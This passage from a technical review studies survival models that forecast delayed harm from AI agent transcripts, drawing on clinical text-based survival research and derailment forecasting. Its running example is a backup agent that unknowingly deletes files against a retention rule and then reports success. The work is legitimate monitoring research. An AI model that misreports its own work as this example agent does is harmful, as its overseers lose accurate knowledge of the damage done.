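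The parser should process every transcript the same way. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses fields much like those above and has a language model propose the parsing rules once, before training.

### Choosing a clock

At the end of step 5, the backup agent has five steps and a few minutes left in its run, and the harm is 23 days away. Steps are a good unit of time for events during a run, such as a rule violation, because minutes depend on how fast the server responds. Counting tool calls is similar but skips steps that only produce text. Neither count can measure the time to a harm that happens after the run ends, so delayed harm needs calendar time. The step number can still be an input to the model.

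Measuring time in comments rather than hours can change a comparison. In *Trouble on the Horizon*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) forecast when online conversations would derail into personal attacks. Their model's first warning came an average of three comments before the attack on Wikipedia and four on Reddit, so Reddit's warnings were earlier by that measure. In hours, Wikipedia's were earlier, with at least three hours of warning in more than half of the conversations, compared with two hours on Reddit.

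### Combining the steps

A text encoder can turn each step into a vector of, say, 1,024 numbers. The developer must then combine the ten vectors into one. Suppose, unrealistically, that one number in each vector is 1 when the step permanently deletes something and 0 otherwise.

Averaging gives 0.1 for the backup run. It would give 0.01 for a 100-step run with one deletion, so a single deletion affects the average less as runs get longer. Averaging also ignores the order of the steps.

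Attention gives each step a learned score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If step 5 of a 10-step run scores 3 points higher than the other steps, which all have the same score, its weight is e³/(e³ + 9), or about 0.69. In a 100-step run, the same step's weight would be about 0.17.

Recurrence updates a running summary after each step. If the summary retains 90% of its previous value at each step, 59% of the signal from step 5 remains after step 10. Recurrent networks can learn to retain more of the useful signal, and processing each new step takes little compute.

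The remaining option is to join all the steps into one text and encode it in a single long-context pass. The encoder can then directly compare "keep for 60 days" in step 4 with "older than 7 days" in step 5. The other methods first compress each step into a separate vector, which can lose either detail. However, an encoder such as BERT has to process the whole text again after each new step, because its representation of each token can depend on later tokens.

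The evidence doesn't clearly favour any of these methods. Order seems to matter in conversations. When Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil trained and tested their recurrent model on shuffled comments, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65% on Wikipedia and from 63.4% to 59.5% on Reddit. Huang and colleagues compared recurrence with pooling on four agent benchmarks using AUPRC, a ranking measure on which random guessing gets a score equal to the event rate. Recurrence was better by 2.4 and 0.5 points on two benchmarks and worse by 2.4 and 1.8 points on the other two. These studies predicted derailment and task failure, so they don't show which method would work best for delayed harm. Averaging is a sensible baseline, and a developer should check that any more complicated method beats it.

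### What truncation loses

Encoders accept a limited number of tokens. *Realtime, Multimodal Invasive Ventilation Risk Monitoring Using Language Models and BOXHED* (Pakbin, Su and colleagues, 2024) predicts when intensive-care patients will need a ventilator, using measurements and radiology notes. Its encoder accepted 512 tokens, so the researchers cut longer notes to that length. Adding the notes raised AUROC, a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5, only from 0.85 to 0.86. The paper lists the token limit as a weakness but does not measure its effect. The small gain may also reflect overlap between the notes and the measurements.

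The backup run has 2,100 tokens. Its first 512 tokens contain only part of the file listing from step 1. Its last 512 contain steps 6 to 10 and the end of the list of deleted files. Neither excerpt includes the 60-day rule or the command that broke it.

Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, used a gentler method, repeatedly removing one token from whichever comment was longest until the conversation fitted the model's input limit. This would leave about 51 tokens for each step of the backup run, which is probably enough to keep the delete command. The 60-day rule would be kept only if it came early in the settings file.

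Cutting either end of a longer run can also remove the step where the agent lost the task. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examines 60 agent runs of 38 to 100 steps. The median position of the step that did most to lose the task was 27% of the way through the run. In nine runs, the agent lost the task within the first five steps, and in another nine, only at the last step.

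Newer encoders have higher input limits. ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens, almost four times the length of the backup run. *EpiLens* (2026), which classifies scientific papers, handles longer texts by splitting each paper into windows and averaging the window vectors.

Researchers have begun to use ModernBERT on agent logs and conversations, but they have not yet used its long context. Wei and colleagues gave it only a short window of recent steps. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) trained ModernBERT-large on single messages from simulated conversations between users and assistants. No published work appears to have applied Ettin, a similar family of encoders, to agent logs. It is therefore still unknown whether a single pass over a whole transcript improves forecasts of harm.

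### Frozen or fine-tuned encoders

The embeddings can contain useful information even if the developer freezes the encoder and trains only the head. In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026), a linear classifier on frozen embeddings of raw coding transcripts predicted whether the agent's solution was correct. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, was 0.82.

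Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the encoder so that the embeddings can emphasise details relevant to harm. It needs more memory and can overfit when the training data contain few harms.

Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, keeps each original weight matrix W and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here B and A are thin matrices. If W is 1,024 by 1,024, it has about 1.05 million weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together have 16,384, or 1.6% as many. This reduction matters less for small encoders because, according to *Pioneer Agent* (2026), updating all their weights is practical.

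No published study appears to compare all three approaches on agent transcripts. When the data include only a few dozen harms, freezing the encoder is the safest start. Low-rank tuning is a reasonable next step if the frozen embeddings don't capture something important.

Pakbin and colleagues first trained a new classification head on a frozen encoder, then fine-tuned both together. The head compressed each note's 768 numbers to between 2 and 32. Two numbers worked as well as 32, which is encouraging for anyone who needs a small survival head. However, they trained the encoder on about 9,500 intensive-care stays in which patients needed ventilation, far more events than an agent developer is likely to have.

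Their fine-tuning label was whether the patient needed ventilation at any later point. For agents, a label like that would again make recent transcripts look safe when harm has not had time to appear. Fine-tuning with the survival loss avoids this.

### Reading the text or the agent's hidden states

The encoders above are separate from the agent and read its transcript as text, so they work with any agent, including one built on a closed model. The alternative is to train the head on the *hidden states* of the agent's own model, which are the vectors it computes while producing each token. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses this method to predict task failure. Hidden states could contain information that the agent never writes down, but obtaining them generally requires the model's weights, and a new version of the model will probably need a new head.

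The data can be hard to obtain even when a model's weights are open. For *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) needed runs from open models with a record of the exact tokens, which most public datasets lack. They then had to replay each run through the model that produced it.

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a compromise in which a separate monitoring model reads the transcript and the safety score comes from that model's hidden states. This requires access to the monitor's weights but not the agent's.

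### One row per step

To forecast harm during a run, the model has to practise on unfinished runs. Prefix training creates one row for each step, containing the transcript up to that point and a label based on what happens later. The backup run gives these rows, among others:

| Text available | Steps until the agent breaks the 60-day rule | Days until harm | Days until harm, as known on 16 March |
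|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4 | 23 | More than 14 |
| Steps 1–4 | 1 | 23 | More than 14 |
| Steps 1–5 | No row: already broken | 23 | More than 14 |
| Steps 1–10 | No row: already broken | 23 | More than 14 |

The row for step 1 has a harmful outcome even though the agent has only listed some files. This is correct for a forecast. Many harmless runs also begin by listing files, so the model should learn that this prefix carries little risk. The deletion at step 5 is rarer in harmless runs, so the predicted risk should rise there.

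All ten rows from the run must go into the same data split. If a developer assigned each row at random, with an 80% chance of training and 20% of testing, the run would have an 89% chance of appearing in both. The model could then match the run's test rows to its training rows and reproduce the outcome.

The extra rows don't add extra harms either. With weekly intervals, a discrete-time head turns each row into four examples (no, no, no, yes), but all 40 describe the same lost file. Long runs also produce more rows than short ones. Huang and colleagues average the training loss within each run so that every run counts equally. *Divergent Paths* (2026) instead cuts each training example at a random step.

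### Lessons from conversation derailment

Researchers forecasting derailment faced this choice of training rows earlier. In 2019, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil trained their model on each conversation up to the last comment before the attack, which is called *static* training. But at test time, the model made a new forecast after every comment.

In 2021, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard pointed out that the model learned to predict whether the *next* comment would be an attack but was tested on whether *any* later comment would be. Their *dynamic* training removed this mismatch by turning each conversation into several prefixes, all labelled with the final outcome. They used only the last three prefixes because using five caused many false alarms, and they gave the shorter ones less weight.

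Dynamic training did make warnings come earlier. On Wikipedia, the share of warnings that came only at the last comment before the attack fell from 17.5% to 7.5%, while F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell by about half a point. On Reddit, F1 fell from about 68.5 to 61.7, probably because the data are noisy. Toxic language appeared before the final comment in 31.9% of the Reddit conversations, compared with 0.1% on Wikipedia, and dynamic training copies each noisy conversation into several rows.

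Yuan and Singh (2023), in *Conversation Modeling to Predict Derailment*, added a second target, the number of comments left before the attack. F1 rose from 66.9 to 68.9 on Wikipedia and from 61.1 to 67.4 on Reddit. But they introduced prefix training at the same time, so it's unclear how much the second target contributed. The Reddit baseline was also weak, scoring below a plain BERT model (67.1). False alarms on Reddit rose from 27.6% to 45.2% of civil conversations, and warnings came slightly later on both sites.

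The distance to derailment is almost a survival time, but Yuan and Singh had to choose a distance for conversations with no attack. They used the length of the longest conversation, which trains the model to predict an attack at an invented time. A survival loss can instead treat these conversations as censored or, if they have really finished, as ended by a competing event.

More recent work has returned to static training. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) used it for all 13 models in their benchmark because earlier research had found it most effective. The best model reached 71.0% accuracy on Reddit, where guessing gives 50%. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) argue in *Wait! There's a Way Out* that static training biases models towards immediate tension. When the leading model raised an alarm, its estimate of the risk fell after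 the next comment 61% of the time.

Much of the information that predicts derailment is in the last comment. When Tran and colleagues gave two models only the latest comment, accuracy fell by just 1.0 and 2.3 points. But the last step of the backup run is a routine report of success, five steps after the deletion. Prefix training therefore makes more sense for delayed harm than the derailment results alone suggest. The Reddit results are still a reason to give early prefixes less weight, especially when the harm labels are unreliable.

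### Leaks that inflate results

A leak gives a model information in testing that it would not have in use. The final length of a run can leak through a field such as "step 3 of 10", although nobody knows that length while the agent is still working. Length often predicts failure. Wei and colleagues found that one small agent's failed runs took 2.8 times as many steps as its successful ones. In a set of coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that final length alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.614. Length is a legitimate input if the forecast is made after the run.

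Testing a model at a fixed fraction of each run also leaks the run's length, because finding the 25% point requires knowing where the run ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure predictor and measured an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% point. At a fixed turn, with a similar amount of the run available, it scored 0.566. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also reports results by fraction of the run, with average AUROCs of at most 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end for the best measure. Those figures suggest the signal appears late in a run, but an operator can't schedule a check halfway through a run of unknown length.

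Text written after the outcome is another source of leakage. Pakbin and colleagues excluded discharge notes because doctors write them at the end of a hospital stay. In the backup example, someone might add "files missing, see incident report" to the log on 25 March, or change the status of step 5 from "OK" to "Reverted". The developer should therefore select text by when someone wrote or edited it, not by where it appears in the log.

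If the same tasks appear in the training and test data, a model can score well by memorising which tasks are hard. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 without using the content of the runs, but it can't distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task. Embeddings make tasks easy to recognise, and in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* they identified the task almost perfectly. Keeping all runs of a task in one split prevents this memorisation, though a model can still learn which kinds of task tend to fail. In the *PrefixGuard* experiments, every test task also appears in the training data, so the results don't show how well the method works on new tasks.

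The agent's identity can cause a similar problem if one version caused more harm than another. The same embeddings identified the agent system with a balanced accuracy of 0.89. When a language model first rewrote each transcript as a short description guided by a task rubric, accuracy at identifying the system fell to 0.20, while accuracy at predicting correctness rose from 0.82 to 0.84. For prefix training, the language model would have to describe each prefix separately, or later events could leak into earlier rows.

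A developer can check for several of these leaks by training a baseline on only the run's length, task and agent version. If the text model doesn't beat this baseline, the text may add nothing. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that length, answer format and difficulty can all predict whether an answer is correct. In one of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' tests, three numbers describing a run's progress ranked failures across tasks better than a probe using 2,048 hidden-state values.

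## Clinical studies of survival models trained on text

Hospitals have data that agent developers lack. Doctors' notes are long and irregular, outcomes can occur years later, and many patients are still alive when the records end. Since 2021, several research groups have trained survival models on embeddings of these notes. The better models rank patients by risk fairly well, with C-indices between 0.7 and 0.8, but there is much less evidence that their predicted probabilities are accurate.

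### Two early models

*BERTSurv* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2021) predicted deaths among 1,860 trauma patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Of these patients, 654 died and 1,206 were discharged alive. ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on clinical notes, encoded up to 512 tokens of notes from the first four hours of each stay. The model joined the resulting vector to 25 measurements and demographic facts.

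Zhao and colleagues trained this network with two losses. With a yes/no loss, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.83 for a network given the measurements but not the notes. With a Cox loss, its C-index was 0.70, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary Cox model.

Both gains are uncertain. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and with about 200 deaths among 558 test patients, an AUROC of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.02. The second comparison is between a neural network and a linear model, so the notes may not explain the difference. The Cox version treats discharge, a competing event, as censoring, so it will overstate the probability of death.

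Lee, Sholle and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Deep Representations of Radiology Reports in Survival Analysis*, studied 11,971 heart-failure patients, of whom 2,602 died. Their encoder, CheXbert, normally labels 14 findings in a radiology report, such as pneumonia. They tested whether its hidden vector, the 768 numbers it computes just before assigning those labels, is more useful for survival analysis than the labels themselves.

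With a Cox head, the C-index was 0.621 ± 0.014 for the labels and 0.674 ± 0.023 for the hidden vector (95% intervals). With a neural Cox head, the corresponding values were 0.658 ± 0.010 and 0.704 ± 0.017. The paper reports an average gain of 5.7% over the earlier baseline, or about 0.057 on scales where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A recurrent network that used each patient's last three reports reached 0.709 ± 0.022, so the older reports added almost nothing.

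For an agent, the equivalent test would compare a list of rule violations with an embedding of the transcript. The radiology result suggests that a short list can leave out useful information. However, Lee and colleagues measured survival from each patient's most recent report, and nearly half of the deaths (1,209) came within 30 days of it. A doctor reading a scan doesn't know whether it will be the patient's last, so the scores describe forecasts from a starting point that could be chosen only in hindsight.

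### Treating a series of reports as a path

Cancer patients accumulate far more text. *SigBERT* (Minchella, Verlingue and colleagues, 2025) used 274,420 reports on 7,121 patients at the Léon Bérard Center, a cancer hospital in Lyon. Of these patients, 4,983 died. The encoder, OncoBERT, had already been fine-tuned on notes from the same hospital. SigBERT averages OncoBERT's token vectors into one vector per report, giving common words less weight, and then compresses each vector from 768 numbers to 25.

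A patient's reports now form a path through a 25-dimensional space. SigBERT summarises this path with its *signature*, a list of numbers that describe how the coordinates change and in what order. The first-order terms are the net changes in each coordinate. The second-order term for coordinates i and j is

S(i, j) = ∫∫ dxᵢ(s) dxⱼ(t), taken over all times s < t

This term multiplies each change in i by the later changes in j. Suppose i rises by 1 in March and j rises by 1 in April. Then S(i, j) = 1 and S(j, i) = 0. If j rises first, the values swap, although the net changes are the same. For an agent, such terms could distinguish a safety check made before a deletion from one made after it.

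SigBERT compresses the vectors first because the number of terms grows quickly with the number of coordinates. There are about 450 million third-order terms for 768 coordinates, but only 15,625 for 25. A Cox model then uses the terms as inputs, with a LASSO penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

SigBERT had a C-index of 0.75 (95% interval 0.742 to 0.760) on 3,561 test patients. A Cox model scored 0.55 using only the last report and 0.57 using the average of all the reports. Part of SigBERT's gain may come from the length of each record rather than from modelling the order of events. Signatures usually include time as a coordinate, and the first-order term for that coordinate is the time from the first report to the last. Although SigBERT left out at least the last 100 days of each record, a patient whose remaining reports span five years must have lived for at least five years.

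Minchella, Chrétien and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *MultiSigBERT* that the original design may leak later information, and they retested the method with a *landmark*, a fixed time at which the model makes its forecast. They set the landmark at 36 months after diagnosis or first hospitalisation. The model used only reports from the 12 months before the landmark to predict survival after it, for patients still under observation at that time. This left 2,527 patients, of whom 1,629 died.

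The C-index from reports alone was 0.741 (95% interval 0.724 to 0.758), so the notes help to predict survival even without this leak. The same design would suit agents that run for months. A developer could make a forecast on day 30 of each deployment that has not yet caused harm, using only the transcripts up to that day.

### What the text adds

Gögl and Yau (2025), in *Multimodal Survival Analysis with Locally Deployable Large Language Models*, tested whether text improves survival prediction over simpler data. They used 8,902 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of cancer data, to fine-tune a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The model received up to 820 tokens of each pathology report, along with basic facts such as age, tumour stage and cancer type. They trained it both to predict survival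 and to write a short prognosis.

*Multimodal Cancer Modeling in the Age of Foundation Model Embeddings* (Song, Borjigin-Wang et al., 2025) used data from 7,982 TCGA patients with 32 types of cancer. It kept every encoder frozen, fitted a separate Cox model to each kind of data, and combined the models' risk scores in a final Cox model. For the text, it used another language model's summaries of the pathology reports and embedded those.

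| Study and measure | Data without text | Score without text | Score with text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, AUROC | Measurements and demographics | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Gögl and Yau, C-index, Cox head | Basic facts | 0.668 | 0.729 |
| Gögl and Yau, C-index, discrete-time head | Basic facts | 0.665 | 0.673 |
| Song and colleagues, C-index | Gene activity and tissue images | 0.774 | 0.788 |

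The text helped in every row, but by very different amounts. Gögl and Yau give no error bars, so their gain of 0.008 with the discrete-time head could easily be noise. Their best Cox model, which combined reports, basic facts and gene activity, reached 0.773, compared with 0.751 for gene activity alone.

Song and colleagues found that the reports alone gave a C-index of 0.752, compared with 0.747 for cancer type and demographics and 0.737 for cancer type alone. Within a single type of cancer, the reports' C-index was lower, at 0.723 for endometrial cancer and 0.556 for one kind of lung cancer. Much of the overall score must therefore come from identifying which cancer the patient has. Models that can identify an agent's task have the same advantage, so a developer should check whether the text still improves predictions among runs of similar tasks.

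Notes can also duplicate the structured data. Adding weight, blood pressure, pulse and a score for physical functioning to the landmark model raised its C-index only from 0.741 to 0.743. *Multimodal BEHRT* (2025), a study of relapse or death within three years of breast cancer surgery, found that a text model and a structured-data model performed about equally well, and that combining them helped slightly. *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues, 2026) also got its best results by combining text with structured data. It predicted death within three months for 2,254 hospital stays, and the patient died within that time in about 11% of them.

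The evidence is less clear on whether a developer should turn numbers into text. In *A Multimodal Dataset for Survival Prediction in Resected Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* (2026), a Cox model had a C-index of 0.652 when it used clinical and genetic variables directly. When it used embeddings of the same variables written as text, its C-index was 0.594 or 0.538, depending on the encoder. *CRUX* (2026) found the opposite for lung cancer patients at outside hospitals. Age, sex, smoking history and tumour location gave a C-index of 0.689 as plain variables and 0.732 as embedded text. An agent developer who has reliable counts, such as the number of files deleted, should at least try giving them to the head directly.

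### Whether the encoder or the head matters more

Noroozizadeh, Kumar and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison in *PMOA-TTS*. They used language models to turn 124,699 published single-patient case reports into timelines of events. In one experiment, they embedded the timelines with nine frozen encoders and predicted time to death, censoring every case at one year. They paired each encoder with two heads, DeepHit and DeepSurv. DeepSurv is a Cox model with a neural network in place of the weighted sum.

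These are six of the nine encoders, using events up to the time of admission. The ranges are standard deviations over five runs.

| Frozen encoder | C-index with DeepHit | C-index with DeepSurv |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.822 ± 0.004 | 0.817 ± 0.011 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.815 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.010 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.757 ± 0.017 | 0.756 ± 0.013 |
| BERT-base | 0.743 ± 0.013 | 0.746 ± 0.009 |
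| ModernBERT-base | 0.718 ± 0.011 | 0.729 ± 0.008 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.653 ± 0.014 | 0.667 ± 0.009 |

In this table, the choice of encoder changed the C-index by up to 0.17, while the choice of head changed it by less than 0.02. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters did almost as well as the one with 70 billion. ModernBERT did poorly despite its long input limit, and its larger version did worst.

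That ranking may not hold for a fine-tuned encoder. Noroozizadeh and colleagues averaged the Llama models' token vectors, but for the BERT-style encoders they used only the vector of a special first token. This choice can matter, since in the SigBERT experiments switching from the first token to a weighted average raised the C-index from 0.70 to 0.75. In a separate experiment on sepsis cases, Noroozizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned the BERT-style encoders to predict whether each of the next eight events would happen within a day. ModernBERT-base had an F1 score of 0.645, compared with 0.584 for the best Llama-based model with a trained head.

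The high scores for survival also call for some caution, because clinicians who write case reports know how the case ended, and this can affect which early symptoms they mention. The Llama models' pretraining data may also have included some of these public reports, with their endings. An agent's transcript contains no such hindsight if the developer removes later edits, so a survival model trained on transcripts will probably score below 0.82.

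Other studies also found large differences between encoders. Lee and colleagues' recurrent head had a C-index of 0.603 ± 0.115 with general-purpose BERT and between 0.692 and 0.713 with four biomedical versions. In the SigBERT study, older word vectors reached at most 0.6 and a general French encoder at most 0.7, compared with 0.75 for OncoBERT. These results suggest using an encoder trained on similar text, which for agents would mean tool calls, code and error messages.

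The choice of head can still matter when data are scarce. In the landmark study, the LASSO-penalised Cox model scored 0.741 and DeepSurv scored 0.600 with the same signature terms. Both models use a Cox loss, so the neural network probably overfitted the training set of about 1,260 patients. Gögl and Yau also found a difference of 0.056 between Cox and discrete-time heads when they used only text. Their Cox model did well with batches of 16 patients, which fits the earlier evidence that small batches can work when events are common.

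Compressing the embeddings can also make predictions less accurate. When Song and colleagues reduced their text embeddings to four numbers, the C-index fell to 0.565, compared with 0.690 for 16 numbers and 0.752 for 256. They used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which reports differ most, whether or not those differences relate to survival. In the earlier ventilator study, two numbers were enough because the researchers had trained the encoder and the compression on the outcome. A developer with only a few dozen recorded harms may not have enough data to do this. The developer could instead train the compression on a more common outcome, such as rule violations, though this may discard some information about harm.

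### Ranking is better tested than calibration

Zhao et al. and Lee et al. measured only ranking. Most later studies also report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of survival and the outcome (1 for alive, 0 for dead). The survival version gives some cases extra weight to make up for censored ones, and the *integrated* Brier score averages the result over time. Lower scores are better. Noroozizadeh et al. also list it among their measures, but their tables comparing encoders and heads show only concordance.

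The C-index and the Brier score can rank models differently. In the landmark study by Minchella and colleagues, the penalised Cox model had the best C-index from reports alone, 0.741, and an integrated Brier score of 0.128 over three years. Cox-Time had a C-index of 0.646 but a better (lower) Brier score, 0.091. A developer choosing transcripts for review would prefer the penalised Cox model, while one who needs the probability of harm might prefer Cox-Time.

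The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a model separates high-risk cases from low-risk ones. The two Lyon studies treat a score well below 0.25 as a sign of good calibration, because a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. That standard is too easy to meet when harm is rare. If 1% of actions cause harm, a model that predicts 1% for every action scores 0.0099. A model that predicts 5% for every action overstates the risk fivefold but still scores 0.0115. A better baseline is the Brier score of a survival curve fitted without the text.

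*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) used a more direct test, comparing predicted risks with observed frequencies for a yes/no outcome. Adding notes to the measurements raised AUROC from 0.760 to 0.786 and AUPRC from 0.137 to 0.191. Yet the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, was 0.213, or about 21 percentage points. This was the best of the three neural models tested. The notes helped identify patients at risk, but a doctor could not have relied on the predicted probabilities.

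### How far the comparison with agents holds

Clinical records pose practical problems similar to those of AI transcripts. Patients in *Multimodal BEHRT* had an average of 34 reports and more than 5,000 words each, far beyond the 512 tokens that many encoders accept. The model also had no survival head to handle censoring, so it needed a yes/no label at three years. The researchers had to drop 6,855 of their 15,150 patients from the labelled data because follow-up was too short. About 6% of the rest relapsed or died, which left roughly 32 such cases in the test set. The AUROC was 0.77, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.84. A test set with 32 harmful agent runs would give a similarly imprecise estimate.

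Medical researchers usually have many more than a few dozen events to learn from. Between 22% and 70% of patients died in the studies by Zhao, Lee and Minchella and their colleagues, whereas serious harm from agents appears to be extremely rare. The clinical results therefore provide little evidence of how well a text model would learn from a few dozen harms.

Death is also harder to miss than harm from an agent. Hospitals may lose touch with a patient, but they rarely record a dead patient as alive for years. Harm from an agent can go unnoticed, and people may decide where to look for it by reading the transcripts. If auditors mainly investigate runs that contain error messages, most recorded harms will come from those runs, and a survival model will learn that error messages predict harm. The model will also score well on test data from the same auditors, even if runs without error messages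 cause as much harm. Auditing a random sample of runs would reduce this bias.

Perhaps the most important difference between clinical notes and AI transcripts is who wrote them. A doctor's note contains an expert's judgement, which the model can partly repeat. Zhao and colleagues found that their encoder gave weight to "severe chest" and "trauma" in the notes of a patient who died, and to "good position" in the notes of one who went home. In the backup example, the agent had not recognised the deletion as a mistake, so it wrote that the backup worked again. A model trained on such transcripts has to infer the danger from the agent's actions, which is probably harder.

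A developer could try to supply the missing judgement by having a second language model write an assessment of each run and embedding it along with the transcript. Song and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because their model-written summaries predicted survival better than the original pathology reports did. But those reports already contained a pathologist's conclusions, which the summariser only had to extract. Nobody appears to have tested whether embedding a written assessment improves forecasts of delayed harm.

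Finally, a developer may replace the model behind an agent several times a year, whereas patients change slowly. The nearest medical equivalent is moving a survival model to another hospital. In *CRUX*, tissue images predicted better than four basic clinical variables at the original hospital, with a C-index of 0.777 compared with 0.638. At outside hospitals, the images scored 0.616 and the clinical variables 0.689. Minchella and colleagues tested SigBERT only at the hospital whose notes had trained its encoder, so its score of 0.75 may not hold elsewhere. Similarly, an agent's writing style could predict harm well for one version of the agent and badly for the next. A developer should therefore test the survival model on a later version of the agent, as well as on held-out runs of the version that supplied the training data.

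## Medical comparisons of prompted language models and trained predictors

The clinical models described so far had to learn from records of when patients died, often thousands of them. A hospital could skip this training by giving a patient's details to a language model and asking how long the patient is likely to live. Several recent studies have compared this approach with trained models on the same patients. Prompted models do surprisingly well on clinical notes, and they can estimate roughly how long people with a given cancer tend to live. They are worse at ranking patients when the data come from tables, and their probabilities are often very inaccurate.

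### Asking for a survival curve

*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. Its method, Survprompt, turns a patient's structured record into a short description of facts such as age, cancer stage, metastases and genetic mutations. It then prompts a language model to explain its reasoning and estimate the probability that the patient will be alive at each half-year mark up to ten years. The prompt is *zero-shot*, meaning it contains no examples of other patients. The researchers tried nine OpenAI models and chose GPT-5.6-Sol, from July 2026, for their main results.

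They compared it with random survival forests, which combine many decision trees and can learn from censored cases. Each forest was trained on data from patients with one cancer type in one of two cohorts. MSK-CHORD is a public dataset of about 25,000 patients, and the Providence cohort has about 91,000 patients from a network of 51 hospitals. Both cover lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic and prostate cancer.

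The main measure was the average error in predicted survival time, and GPT-5.6-Sol often came close to the forests. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, its error was 5.52 years, lower than the forest's 6.58, although the 95% intervals overlap slightly. For pancreatic cancer in Providence, its error was 2.93 years and the forest's was 2.77. The gap was wider for colorectal cancer in Providence, where GPT-5.6-Sol's error was 7.71 years and the forest's was 6.54.

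The forests ranked patients better for every cancer in both cohorts, including the one where GPT-5.6-Sol had the lower error:

| Cancer and cohort | Error in years, GPT-5.6-Sol | Error in years, forest | C-index, GPT-5.6-Sol | C-index, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 | 6.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Lung, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 | 2.16 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Lung, Providence | 4.70 | 4.32 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

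### How a model can be close on time but worse at ranking

Suppose four patients live for 1, 2, 3 and 4 years. A model that predicts 2.5 years for everyone has an average error of one year, but it doesn't rank the patients, so its C-index is 0.5. A model that predicts 3, 4, 5 and 6 years has an average error of two years and a perfect C-index of 1.

GPT-5.6-Sol probably did well on average error because published statistics describe how long people with each cancer and stage tend to live. Ranking patients who have the same cancer also depends on smaller details and how they combine, which a forest can learn from outcomes. An experiment on the lung cancer patients partly supports this explanation. In MSK-CHORD, both models had a C-index of 0.70 when they received only the stage and progression of the disease. Adding all the other details raised the forest's score to 0.76 but GPT-5.6-Sol's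 to only 0.72. In Providence, however, the extra details improved the two models' scores by similar amounts (0.11 and 0.09).

The prostate result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly two-thirds of the survival times used to measure the error were themselves estimates. Only 35% of the 643 test patients had died, and the average recorded time was 3.1 years. For each patient who was still alive, the researchers estimated a survival time from the training data and measured the error against that estimate. GPT-5.6-Sol also had a lower error for breast cancer in Providence, but only 16% of those patients had died, and Zambrano Chaves and colleagues describe the errors for that group as lower bounds.

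This problem would be far worse with agents. If one action in 1,000 leads to harm, nearly every survival time would be an estimate, and the average error would mostly measure agreement with those estimates. A developer would learn more from checking the ranking and the predicted probabilities.

### Which forecasts were calibrated

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues also used D-calibration, a test of whether predicted survival curves are consistent with the observed event times. According to their results section, Survprompt failed for every cancer in both cohorts, but according to their discussion, it was well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer in Providence. The supplementary table supports the results section, since Survprompt failed in all ten groups, with p-values below 0.001 for those two cancers. The forests passed for all five cancers in MSK-CHORD and for pancreatic cancer in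 Providence.

A test like this detects smaller deviations in larger groups, so some of the failures in Providence, where one group had 9,280 test patients, may reflect modest errors. But group size can't explain the difference between the methods. On only 622 test patients with pancreatic cancer in MSK-CHORD, the forest passed comfortably and Survprompt failed.

Survprompt's average survival curves matched the observed ones for about three years in MSK-CHORD and five in Providence, then became too pessimistic. Randomness in the model's answers contributed little to this error, since repeating the prompts three times changed a patient's predicted survival by only about 0.23 years. A consistent bias is easier to correct than random error, but the correction requires outcome data. The correction also can't improve the ranking of patients if it lowers everyone's predicted risk in the same way.

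The forests were trained on many deaths, about 900 or more each if patients in the training sets died at the same rate as those in the test sets. The study did not train forests on smaller samples, so it can't show how many deaths a trained model needs before it ranks patients better than GPT-5.6-Sol.

### Training a language model on pairs of patients

A developer can also train the language model itself on outcomes. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis*. Their method, *LLMSurvival*, prompts a model with descriptions of two patients to predict which of them will have the event first. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on pairs whose order was known. These are the usable pairs described earlier, so training can include censored patients, who made up 78.5% of the comparison patients in the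 intensive-care data.

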